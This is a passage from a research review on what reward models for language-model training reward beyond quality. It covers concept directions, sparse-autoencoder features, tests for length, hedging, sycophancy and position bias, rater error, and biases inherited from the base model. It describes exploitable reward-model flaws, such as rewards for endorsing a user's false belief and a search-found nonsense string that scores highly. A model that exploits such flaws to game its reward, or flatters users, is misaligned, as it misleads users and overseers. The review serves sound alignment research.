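The 30-point effect is also suspiciously large. The average gap between preferred and rejected answers was 6.4 points for helpfulness, so a swap that turned one answer into the other would change the score by about that much. An effect nearly five times as large suggests that mixing the early activations of two different texts produced a hidden state unlike that of any real text.

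The negative correlations are therefore weak evidence, and Nadaf also warns that each one comes from a single pair. Patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes per pair, compared with about 10 seconds for attribution, so large samples are slow to collect. Whatever the sample size, though, we can't infer from a component's contribution along w what would happen to the score without it.

### Comparing w with named traits

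The cosine between w and a trait's concept direction should show whether the reward model favours that trait. Nadaf computed this cosine for six traits in Skywork's model. Nadaf also scaled each concept direction to length 1, added multiples of it to the hidden state, and measured the slope, which is the change in score per unit added.

| Trait | Cosine with w | Slope | Slope divided by cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
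| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The score rose in a straight line as more of each direction was added, and Nadaf takes this as a strong sign that the model represents agreement, for one, as a linear direction. However, the library adds the direction at the final layer by default, where little remains except the head. Adding α units of a direction v there changes the score by

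w·(h + αv) − w·h = α (w·v) = α ‖w‖ cos(w, v)

This is a straight line for any v, including a random one, and its slope is the cosine multiplied by the length of w. The last column of the table is nearly constant, as the formula implies, so the slopes give almost no information beyond the cosines. Adding the direction at an earlier layer would be a better test, because the rest of the network would have to process it.

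Confidence and hedging are opposites, yet the concept directions for both have positive cosines with w, as do those for the other four traits. If the two directions captured only confidence and hedging, their cosines should have opposite signs. Perhaps the texts written to show each trait were also longer or more polished than the texts written to lack it, which would give all the concept directions a shared component unrelated to their traits.

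Such accidents are likely because score differences vary far more widely along Skywork's head than along the rest of the refitted direction, as Eldagla and colleagues' results implied. Almost any systematic difference between two sets of texts could therefore show up along w. A cosine of 0.25 is far above what random vectors would give, but a better comparison would be the cosines of traits that nobody expects to affect the score.

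Nadaf's library also tests some traits directly, by scoring pairs of answers with the same content but different styles. Skywork's model gave lower scores to the confident versions and to the longer versions, although confidence and verbosity both had positive cosines. The test used only two pairs for confidence and three for length, so it proves little, but its results don't support the cosines.

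Eldagla and colleagues compared 11 concept directions with the same head and found a pattern that looks more reassuring. The cosines were positive for helpfulness (0.49), factuality (0.46) and safety (0.42), and negative for sycophancy (−0.40) and repetition (−0.39). But the 11 directions overlap heavily. Those for safety and "values" had a cosine of 0.98 with each other, and the effective rank of the whole set was only 3.48. The positive result for helpfulness may therefore partly duplicate the one for factuality.

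### The same trait, written by two models

A language model usually writes the contrasting texts. Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the choice of model matters. They gave two models the same prompts for six traits, computed each trait's concept direction separately from each model's texts, and measured the cosine between the two directions.

| Trait | Cosine between the two versions |
|---|---|
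| Creativity | 0.953 |
| Formatting | 0.930 |
| Diversity | 0.831 |
| Fluency | 0.775 |
| Confidence | 0.758 |
| Repetition | −0.248 |

The mean is 0.667, but repetition pulls it down; the other five average 0.85. Sampling noise can't explain the disagreement. When the researchers split one model's texts into halves and computed a direction from each half, the two directions had a cosine between 0.85 and 0.99. Both models' texts about repetition looked correct on inspection, yet their directions were partly opposed.

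Geometry limits how far this can change a reading of w. Let a be the cosine between w and the first version of a concept direction, and c the cosine between the two versions. The second version's cosine with w must lie in the range

ac ± √(1 − a²) √(1 − c²)

For creativity, a is −0.383 and c is 0.953, so the second cosine lies between −0.65 and −0.09. The reward model's head therefore points away from creativity whichever model wrote the texts. For confidence, a is 0.252 and c is 0.758, so the second cosine lies between −0.44 and 0.82 and could in principle be positive or negative. These ranges are worst cases. If the disagreement between the versions were unrelated to w, the second cosine for confidence would be about 0.19, but we can't assume that because text differences tend to spread out along w.

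Eldagla and colleagues recommend that researchers report which model wrote the texts or average the direction over several models. Averaging would reduce the effect of any one model's quirks, but it wouldn't remove a flaw that all the models share, such as writing more polished text when asked to show a trait.

### Breaking the hidden state into features

Concept directions require someone to choose the traits in advance. Sparse autoencoders avoid this. They are networks trained to rebuild each hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features:

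h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly it is active, which is zero for most features in any one text. Multiplying by w gives

score ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + constant

so w·dᵢ is the number of points that feature i adds per unit of activity. If a feature for apologies had w·d = 0.5 and an activity of 3 in some answer, it would add 1.5 points. A large w·d doesn't make a feature important, because the feature may almost never be active. Nadaf's library can compute these values, but Nadaf lists the experiment as future work: do a few features account for most of the score?

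Eldagla and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on the hidden states of Skywork's model. They listed the 50 features that best matched the pretrained head and the 50 that best matched their refitted direction. They report that the two lists shared one feature on PRISM and two on Community Alignment, yet the two directions' scores were strongly correlated. A list of top features can therefore change almost completely while the scores remain similar. The cosine has the same weakness.

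Removing a feature and rerunning the model gives stronger evidence. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 forum study, did this with a reward model of about 7 billion parameters. It used a fast approximation to pick the 300 features that seemed to matter most, then removed them one at a time. Removing a feature for the phrase "I don't know" raised one preferred answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the score when an answer contained parts of a web address. One reader counted the training pairs in which only one answer contained "https://". The answer with the link was rejected in 940 pairs and preferred in 199, so the model had probably learned a real pattern in its data.

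But the features didn't fully explain the scores. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, and removing four related features took away only part of the gain. Removing the five strongest web-address features didn't close the gap for web addresses either. The study looked only at the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences, and its reward model was weak. The study's autoencoders also worked worse on later layers, which is a concern for the w·d method because it requires a good dictionary at the last layer.

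### Reward models made of features

SARM, the model that computes its score from the middle of a Llama network, avoids this approximation because its score is defined as a weighted sum of features, with no remainder. Zhang, Shi and colleagues first trained a sparse autoencoder on ordinary text. The largest version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active at once. They then froze the autoencoder and trained the layers below it, together with one weight per feature, on preference pairs.

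This interpretation depends on the names given to the features. GPT-4o chose each name based on texts that activated the feature. The features with negative weights include "harmful actions and advice", and those with positive weights include "ethical considerations". The examples for "ethical considerations" include a warning about sharing sensitive information, but also the sentence "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If stock closing lines activate this feature, a policy could earn its reward without considering ethics at all.

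As one check on the names, Zhang, Shi and colleagues increased the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe answers. The scores of good answers to safety prompts rose, while the scores of all other answers barely moved. That feature was therefore selective, but they reported this test for only one of the 65,536 features.

High accuracy doesn't show that the features' names are right either. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with a layer of the same size that started from random values, the score on RewardBench 2 fell from 73.6 to 68.4. Meaningful features seem to help, but the model without them still beat ArmoRM, which scored 66.5.

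Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used far fewer features in *SparseRM* and left the language model frozen. They chose 128 features that were active more often in good answers and 128 that were active more often in bad ones, then trained a small network on the hidden state's projections onto those 256 directions. With about 1,000 training pairs per task, SparseRM had the highest accuracy on truthfulness of the five reward models they compared, and it beat most of the others on safety. The language model must therefore have contained the relevant information before any reward training. However, the small network is non-linear, so a feature has no fixed weight that a person could look up. They also chose the features separately for each task, based on how often they were active, which doesn't show that any of them represents truth in general.

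### Do named outputs measure what their names say?

ArmoRM takes a different approach and has one output for each of 19 named qualities. A second network looks at the prompt and decides how much weight each output gets. Leaving aside a fixed linear correction, the score is

score = g₁(x)(w₁·h + b₁) + … + g₁₉(x)(w₁₉·h + b₁₉)

where gₖ(x) is the weight of quality k for prompt x, and the weights add up to 1. The two answers in a preference pair share a prompt, so a single direction, g₁(x)w₁ + … + g₁₉(x)w₁₉, still determines their ranking. It just changes from prompt to prompt.

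Nadaf's results for ArmoRM use the plain average of the 19 directions. The largest cosine between that average and any concept direction was 0.080, and Nadaf concludes that ArmoRM's reward doesn't align cleanly with any single concept. But for many prompts the average may be far from the direction ArmoRM actually uses. Consistent with this, the ratio of slope to cosine ranges from 0.05 to 0.10 for ArmoRM, whereas it was almost constant for Skywork's model.

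ArmoRM's developers trained each of the 19 outputs to predict ratings of one quality, so each output is named after a rating scale. Good qualities tend to occur together. For example, more correct answers are usually more helpful, so an output named "helpfulness" could predict helpfulness ratings well by tracking correctness. Nadaf found that the concept directions in ArmoRM for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity had pairwise cosines between 0.34 and 0.95, which would make them hard to separate.

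Ordinary preference pairs can't show whether an output measures the quality it is named after. Raters may prefer the shorter of two answers because it is more accurate, while a perfect verbosity output would score the longer one higher. A better test would use pairs that differ in only one quality. HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, could supply some. If the helpfulness output ranked pairs that differ only in helpfulness no better than the safety output did, its name would be misleading.

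Concept-bottleneck reward models first compute named concepts, then compute the score only from those. This limits how a flaw can affect the score, but a concept's output can still reflect something other than the concept it is named for. If longer answers tend to get higher helpfulness ratings, length can affect the score through the helpfulness output.

*Probing Preference Representations* addresses a related question with the MRMBench benchmark. For each of six qualities, the researchers froze a reward model and trained a new classifier on its hidden states to predict human ratings. The best 8-billion-parameter model averaged 79.6% on the easy version, compared with 75.2% for a baseline built on a Llama model of the same size. The paper is inconsistent about whether the baselines were also trained on preference pairs, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from reward training.

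Some of the scores probably don't reflect anything the reward models learned. Five reward models from different families had exactly the same accuracy on complexity, 90.9%, most likely because their classifiers always chose the more common label.

MRMBench replaces the reward head with a new classifier, so it can show that the hidden state contains information about harmlessness, but not that the reward-head direction w uses it. The classifier's accuracy on each quality correlated strongly, above 0.8, with how well policies did on that quality after reinforcement learning. However, the ten reward models compared differed mainly in how much preference data they were trained on, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs, and more data could have improved both measures.

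The researchers also propose a way to identify which qualities a particular score relies on. They measure the distance from an answer's hidden state to the typical hidden states for each quality, and treat a short distance as a sign that the score relies on that quality. But this calculation doesn't involve w, so two reward models with identical hidden states and opposite heads would get the same explanation even though they would rank every pair in opposite ways.

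The distances are more useful for detecting unfamiliar answers. During reinforcement learning, the researchers left out answers that were far from all the typical states, and the policy's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%. Leaving out the same number of answers at random lowered it to 54.3%.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Another option is to look only at the scores, without examining the network's internals. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) does this exhaustively for single-token answers. Ten open reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. The method needs no concept directions or feature names, and it works as well for ArmoRM, whose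 direction changes, as for Skywork's model.

Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different results. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups.

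Christian and colleagues then compared the models' rankings with human ones from EloEverything, a website where about 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. They had each reward model score about 7,500 of these items as answers to a question similar to the one users saw. The models' rankings agreed more with each other (average Kendall's τ of 0.55) than with the human ranking (0.29). People ranked "Black people" around 200th, whereas the average rank across the models was about 6,590th. The researchers suggest that training for harmlessness is responsible, because words for minority groups appear disproportionately often in rejected answers.

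The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models. The website's users chose to take part and aren't a representative sample, they saw pictures, and the site asked them only which item they ranked higher. One-word answers are also unlike most of the text that reward models are trained on. But these objections apply to all ten models, so they don't explain why their rankings differ. Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first, while ArmoRM ranked "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first.

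The scores depended on the question, not only on how pleasant a word was. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever instead of the best, negative words scored higher, as they should. Some answers, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both questions, and many tokens scored badly on both. More common words also tended to score higher. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, this effect was still significant in two of the ten models for the "best" question and in eight for the "worst" question.

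Scoring every possible answer quickly becomes impractical as answers get longer. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, there are about 65 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, the researchers used a search method that keeps swapping tokens to raise the score, which finds high-scoring strings but not necessarily the highest. On the original one-word question, "LOVE" had scored 4.6 with the Gemma-based model. The search found a three-token answer that scored 9.4, made up of two asterisks, the word "LIFE" and a full stop.

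## What does the score reward besides quality, and where does that come from?

The most direct way to find out what a reward model rewards besides quality is to score pairs of answers that differ in only one property. This method depends on knowing that both answers are equally good, which is easy to check for some properties and very hard for others.

### Five reward models, one change at a time

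In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on five open reward models. The oldest is a 2023 model from OpenAssistant, built on DeBERTa, a small language model. Three belong to Skywork's newer V2 series and share a training pipeline, but they start from different base models, the pretrained language models that developers turn into reward models. The fifth comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI).

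To test the effect of length, the researchers had a Llama model attempt school mathematics problems 100 times each. For each problem, they kept one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had the model rewrite the correct solution more wordily, to an average of 477 words. A reward model unaffected by padding would prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often before and after the rewrite.

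The other tests in the table used short answers to questions from four benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. To test hedging, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer. To test agreement, they added the user's guess to the question and counted only questions that the reward model got right without the guess. To test position, they listed the possible answers in the question and moved the correct one from first to last.

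| | DeBERTa | Skywork Qwen 0.6B | Skywork Qwen 8B | AllenAI Llama 8B | Skywork Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, concise correct solution (%) | 49.5 | 79.3 | 84.9 | 81.2 | 75.2 |
| Accuracy, verbose correct solution (%) | 83.7 | 67.5 | 71.0 | 56.2 | 67.7 |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | 9.4 | 30.6 | 23.1 | 22.6 | 27.1 |
| Agreement with a wrong user (%) | 63.3 | 43.1 | 23.7 | 58.3 | 30.8 |
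| Agreement with a correct user (%) | 60.2 | 84.0 | 95.9 | 99.6 | 89.3 |
| Accuracy gap between first and last position, mathematics (points) | 37.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 18.2 | 24.3 |

DeBERTa did no better than guessing when the two solutions were about equally long, but chose the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was much longer, so it was evidently choosing by length. The four newer models' accuracy fell by between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct solution was verbose. Fein and colleagues think this is an overcorrection, because the developers had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers. But if rewriting the correct solutions to be verbose also introduced mistakes, those mistakes would explain part of the drop.

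A cruder measure gives the opposite impression of the newer models. On RewardBench 2, score correlated positively with answer length for all five models, at 0.27 to 0.47 for the newer four and 0.61 for DeBERTa. Those correlations mix answers to different prompts, whose scores aren't comparable. When Fein and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, on another dataset, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value. Plotting score against length across many prompts is therefore a poor test for length bias.

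The hedge lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Hedged correct answers often lost to plain wrong ones. Preferring a plain correct answer to a hedged correct one is fine, and Fein and colleagues count that as the right order. Suppose a hedge lowers an answer's score by 2 points. A correct answer that was ahead by 3 points still wins, but one that was ahead by 1 point now loses. If the penalty is roughly constant, hedging lowers accuracy most on questions where the reward model could barely tell right from wrong, which are also where a hedge would be most appropriate.

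Hedging a wrong answer should raise its score, since the hedged version misleads less. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Skywork's Llama model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain one only 2.4% of the time. When it had initially ranked the correct answer wrongly, it scored the plain version of that answer above the hedged one 98.6% of the time. One exception was AllenAI's model, which scored hedged wrong answers higher 62.6% of the time on one benchmark. In a related test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer. The label a reward model scored highest correlated only weakly with whether the model had chosen correctly, with correlations between 0.00 and 0.35.

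DeBERTa agreed with users about equally often whether they were right or wrong. The newer models took correctness into account but still favored a wrong suggestion in 24% to 58% of cases. This result is much stronger because it covers only questions the model could answer. When a reward model doesn't know the answer, it is reasonable for it to defer to a user who might know better.

Position is the clearest bias, because the order of the options can't make an answer better. Fein and colleagues report that accuracy on a multiple-choice version of the test deviated by 2% to 28% across positions A to D. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the newer models tended to favour the first. Developers rarely use reward models on multiple-choice questions, so this bias matters less in practice than the hedging result.

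Last, the researchers tested whether the reward models favor the writing styles of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they computed how probable each of 4,800 answers was under that model compared with the others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. Squaring those larger correlations suggests that a single language model's style is associated with 4% to 16% of the variation in reward ranks. This is weaker evidence of bias than the other tests provide, because the researchers did not hold quality fixed. If a language model tends to assign higher probability to good answers, even a perfect reward model would show a correlation.

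### Legal answers with a planted flaw

Most of these questions have one short correct answer. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested longer professional answers with RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs. Its main part has 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and the good ("gold") answers, partly from examples written by language models. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each gold answer to include one specific flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing step of reasoning, while keeping its length and structure. Three law students reviewed the pairs under the attorneys' supervision. The flawed answers averaged 1.01 times the length of the gold ones, so a preference for long answers can't explain much.

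The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an existing test in which the worse answer is off-topic or hides its faults with polished writing. Liu and colleagues set aside some of the legal pairs to develop a correction and tested eight reward models on the remaining 967.

| Reward model | Size (billions of parameters) | Gold answer preferred, all pairs (%) | Gold answer preferred, caveats stripped (%) | Lowest of 13 subcategories (%) |
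|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 | 0.6 | 67.5 | 71.4 | 33.9 |
| InternLM2 | 1.8 | 70.0 | 74.3 | 45.7 |
| GRM Llama 3.2 | 3 | 74.2 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Skywork V2 Llama 3.2 | 3 | 82.8 | 75.7 | 65.7 |
| RM-Mistral | 7 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 43.5 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 | 8 | 84.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| FsfairX Llama 3 | 8 | 71.8 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| InternLM2 | 20 | 79.9 | 77.1 | 61.4 |

Five of the eight models did worse than chance in at least one subcategory, which the averages don't show. GRM scored the gold answer higher in 74% of all pairs, but in only 15 of the 70 pairs where GPT-5-mini had removed the appropriate caveats. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so GRM must have been rewarding something in the stripped answers. In another subcategory of answers that pander to the user, it was right 98.6% of the time. Larger models weren't reliably better, since a 3-billion-parameter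 Skywork model beat the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2.

GPT-5-mini wrote every flawed legal answer, which weakens the design because the two answers in a pair may differ in style as well as in the planted flaw. But if the models strongly rewarded GPT-5-mini's prose, their results would have been lower in every legal subcategory, and in one subcategory six of the eight models ranked every pair correctly.

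### When is a feature a bias?

We can't call a feature a bias without saying what else we are holding fixed, because the same feature can be useful in one response and not in another. A caveat adds little to a correct answer to a trivia question, but it may be the most important sentence in a piece of legal advice. Similarly, a longer explanation can be more complete or just padded.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines spurious features relative to a list of features and a particular collection of answers. A feature is spurious if, once we know the prompt and all the other features on the list, knowing it does not change the expected true quality. Otherwise it is structurally relevant.

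Suppose the list contains length and completeness. If longer answers are no better than shorter ones that are equally complete, length is spurious. If we take completeness off the list, length becomes relevant, because longer answers are better on average when we don't control for completeness. Whether length is relevant also depends on the collection of answers. Extra length may usually add content to answers of 50 to 200 words but only repetition to answers of 2,000 words. A reward model could learn from the short answers that length is a good sign and be wrong about the long ones.

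Lamparth and colleagues point out that preference data alone can't fully settle which features matter causally. If the number of useful points rises in step with the number of words, a reward model that counts words and one that counts useful points will rank the training pairs the same way and fit the raters' choices equally well. To separate them, someone has to write answers in which word count and useful points don't rise together, as Fein and colleagues did with their padded solutions, or obtain a trusted measure of quality.

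Their standard was that padding shouldn't make a wrong solution score higher than a correct one. This is weaker than requiring that scores not depend on length at all, but it seems the better test. A reader might well prefer the shorter of two correct solutions, so it isn't an error for a reward model to score the shorter one higher.

Open-ended questions often have no answer key, but people can judge the altered answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each one to exaggerate that feature. Because rewriting can also change other things, such as fluency, they had the model rewrite the result again to remove the feature, then compared the two rewritten answers. Three people judged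 each pair, and the researchers took the majority vote.

Four reward models, all trained on Skywork's preference data, disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of the pairs on average. Across the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose the response in which a feature was stronger (average correlation −0.12), while a reward model was more likely to choose it (+0.36).

The averages combine features on which the reward models mostly match people's preferences with features on which they mostly don't. The models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, the largest apparent bias in the study. Their ranking differed from people's in only about 15% of those pairs, so people must have preferred the list in roughly three quarters of the pairs or more, and if favoring lists is a mistake, the raters make it too. For jargon and vagueness, the models' ranking differed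 from people's more than half the time, so the problem with these two features is that the scores don't follow the raters' choices.

### Raters who reward the wrong thing

Some biases are already present in raters' choices. According to Bharadwaj and colleagues, Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that answer length correlated with the preference labels in common datasets. The same year, Sharma and colleagues found in human preference data that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. A reward model that predicts such raters perfectly will reward agreement, which is part of the gap between what raters choose and what people value.

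Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived when a bias among raters becomes a bias in the reward. When a user states a false belief, an answer can endorse it or correct it. For a pair with one answer of each kind, let P be the probability that raters prefer the endorsing answer. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters, the endorsing answer's score minus the correcting answer's equals the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). Endorsing answers therefore have a higher average reward than corrections exactly when the average log-odds are positive.

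The reward can favour correction on average even when raters prefer endorsement most of the time. Suppose raters compare one endorsing answer with ten corrections. They prefer the endorsing answer to each of nine clumsy corrections 60% of the time, but they prefer the tenth correction, an excellent one, 99% of the time. The log-odds in favour of the endorsing answer are 0.41 in nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth, which averages to −0.09.

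Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that endorse a user's mistake. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 answers per prompt that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. Raters may not be to blame, since a reward model could also favour a false answer because it hasn't learned the correct one. That explanation fits Fein and colleagues' results poorly, though, because they kept only questions that the model could answer.

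Shapira and colleagues offer two possible reasons why raters favour agreement. A rater may find a supportive answer kinder or more pleasant, even when the rater knows that the user is wrong. Or the rater may share the user's mistaken belief and mark the correction as an error. The researchers conjecture that the second problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because then the rater and the user share every misconception. An experiment could test this conjecture by having the prompt's author and an independent rater judge the same answers.

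The second reason is part of a wider problem, which is that raters often can't check what they read. A rater who doesn't know the law can't tell that a citation is invented, but can tell that the answer sounds confident. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague answers may escape criticism for a similar reason, since a broad claim is harder to disprove than a specific one. However, their own human judges didn't favor vague answers the way the reward models did. Raters' inability to check answers is a plausible explanation, but these studies give much less direct evidence for it than for raters simply liking answers that agree with them.

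Developers often try to remove rater error by collecting several judgements and taking the majority verdict. Suppose each of three raters is wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 21.6% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 30% of the time, and their perfect agreement makes the label look reliable. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the term "rater state bias" for errors caused by the condition raters are in when they work. It argues that these errors may be correlated, because raters share working conditions, and that the usual checks on agreement won't remove them.

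### Disagreement and unclear comparisons

Raters also differ from each other for good reasons, and a scalar reward model must combine their choices into one score. Suppose three quarters of the raters have no legal training and choose a confident answer over a careful one 70% of the time. The other quarter know the law and choose the careful answer 95% of the time. In the pooled data, the confident answer wins 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 54% of the comparisons, so it gets the higher score. If we fitted a score to each group separately and averaged the two by group size, the careful answer would score about 0.10 higher. Pooling gives the experts' strong preference less weight than its strength would suggest. Adding more raters from the same two groups wouldn't help.

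The pooled score in this example reproduces the pooled choices, so the loss again comes from the gap between raters' choices and what people value. How much this loss matters in practice is less clear. Eldagla and colleagues fitted personal reward directions to two human datasets and found almost no gain.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined labels that a reward model fails to learn by comparing two OpenAssistant reward models. Both had trained on three other datasets, and the second had also trained on Anthropic's widely used dataset of 160,800 human preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. The first model agreed with the raters on 57% of Anthropic's pairs. The second agreed on 74%, so it still disagreed with the raters on 26% of the pairs it had trained on. On 8% of the pairs, the first model agreed with the raters and the second did not.

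Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label each answer for two target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and for 17 "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a reward model might learn by accident. In 73% of the pairs, GPT-4 Turbo saw no difference between the two answers in the target features, and when the researchers read pairs themselves, they often couldn't tell the answers apart either. Many of the 26% may therefore be near-ties, where a small change in either score reverses the ranking.

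Near-ties explain only part of the disagreement. Where GPT-4 Turbo did see a difference, it agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked as the raters had, but in only 34% of the pairs that both ranked the other way. Perhaps the raters made mistakes in the second group and the reward models ranked those pairs correctly. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models may also share preferences that the raters lacked. The study has no independent measure of quality, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Revel and colleagues also warn that some of the labels change when a different language model assigns them.

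If the raters were wrong, a reward model that disagrees with them is closer to what people value. The gap between the model and the raters can therefore partly cancel the gap between the raters and what people value, so higher accuracy on noisy labels isn't always an improvement.

### Features that go together in the data

A reward model can also acquire a bias from raters who judge well. If raters choose complete answers and complete answers tend to contain lists, training raises the score for lists as well as for completeness. The raters chose those answers because they were complete, not because they contained lists, so this bias is part of the gap between the score and raters' choices.

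Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for such patterns in 2,500 pairs from the training data for their four reward models. When only one answer contained a list, raters had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. They had chosen the only answer with jargon just 54.4% of the time, yet the reward models scored jargon highly enough to contradict people in more than half of the controlled pairs.

The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain how a slight imbalance can have such a large effect. If jargon were the only thing the reward model could use, a win rate of 54.4% would give jargon a bonus of log(0.544 / 0.456) ≈ 0.18 points. For lists, the bonus would be 0.64. A difference of 0.18 rarely decides an ordinary pair, because the answers differ in many other ways, but even a tiny bonus can decide nearly all the controlled pairs, where the answers are supposed to be otherwise identical. The percentages in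 such tests therefore show the direction of the score's bias but not its size.

A reward model can therefore have a bias without doing noticeably worse on ordinary preference pairs. The bias matters more when someone compares many answers of about the same quality, because the small bonus it adds then determines which one scores highest.

Revel and colleagues used a regression to estimate how many points each feature of an answer added to the score, comparing answers to the same prompt and holding the other features constant. Before training on Anthropic's data, the reward model scored harmless answers 0.85 points lower than harmful ones. Afterwards it scored them 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points. The new data thus taught the model to reward harmlessness, one of the intended qualities, and weakened its unintended preference for eloquence. The eloquence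 bonus was still more than a third as large as the one for harmlessness.

These estimates come from correlations, and eloquent answers might be better in ways that none of the 19 labels recorded. To check more directly, Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. When a preferred answer became less positive, or a rejected one more positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by 12% to 13%. The effect is small, but judging by the labels, positive sentiment had no bearing on which answer was more helpful or less harmful.

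Unintended features are also correlated with each other. Longer answers, for instance, may be more flattering. According to Lamparth and colleagues, this is why suppressing one bias can strengthen another.

### What the base model brings

A reward model starts out as a pretrained language model, and preference training changes only part of what it has learned. In the one-word test by Christian and colleagues, a Gemma-based reward model gave its top score to "LOVE" and a Llama-based one gave its top score to "freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

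Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this pattern was general. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing ever and half about the worst, and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. "Agency" words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual achievement, while "communion" words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. Across ten leading reward models, those based on Llama ranked agency words higher than those based on Gemma did, and ranked communion words lower. The differences reversed for questions about the worst thing, as they should if the models differ in what they value. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

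The base models showed the same split before any reward training. When asked the questions directly, Llama language models gave relatively more probability to agency words, and Gemma models to communion words. This was true of both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

To rule out differences in developers' methods, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two narrowed at first, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. This is the clearest case of the score differing from raters' choices, because the raters can't be responsible for a difference between two models trained on the same choices.

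More data reduced the difference between the Llama and Gemma models, and about 100,000 pairs from another dataset removed most of it. But a model based on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Two published reward models from another team, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, also differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. That team had added a term to the loss to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved the base model's values.

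To save computation, Christian and colleagues trained small added matrices and left the original weights frozen. Training all the weights might erase more of the base model's preferences, so the experiments could exaggerate how much of them remains. The reliance on one-word answers seems a less serious limitation, since they note that longer answers found by automated search showed similar patterns.

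Neither reward model is clearly wrong, since people disagree about whether love or freedom matters more. The problem is that no rater or developer chose which one the score should favor. Raters rarely compare two answers that differ only in this respect, so their comparisons leave this part of the score largely undetermined, and it comes from the base model instead.

Fein and colleagues' results suggest that more mundane biases may also depend on the base model. Skywork's two 8-billion-parameter V2 models went through the same pipeline, yet moving the correct answer from first to last changed math accuracy by 7.5 points for the Qwen-based model and 24.3 points for the Llama-based one. Some of that difference could be due to chance in training, though, since there is only one trained model of each kind.

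## Why does optimising an imperfect score widen the gap?

Choosing answers by their score favours good answers, but it also favours answers whose score is too high. The harm depends on the errors in the score. If they resemble ordinary random noise, quality keeps rising as selection gets stricter, but more slowly than the score. If a few errors are enormous, or if the largest errors belong to bad answers, quality can stall or fall. Most results on this question are theorems about simplified cases, and researchers have tested only some of them on reward models for language.

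### Four variants of Goodhart's law

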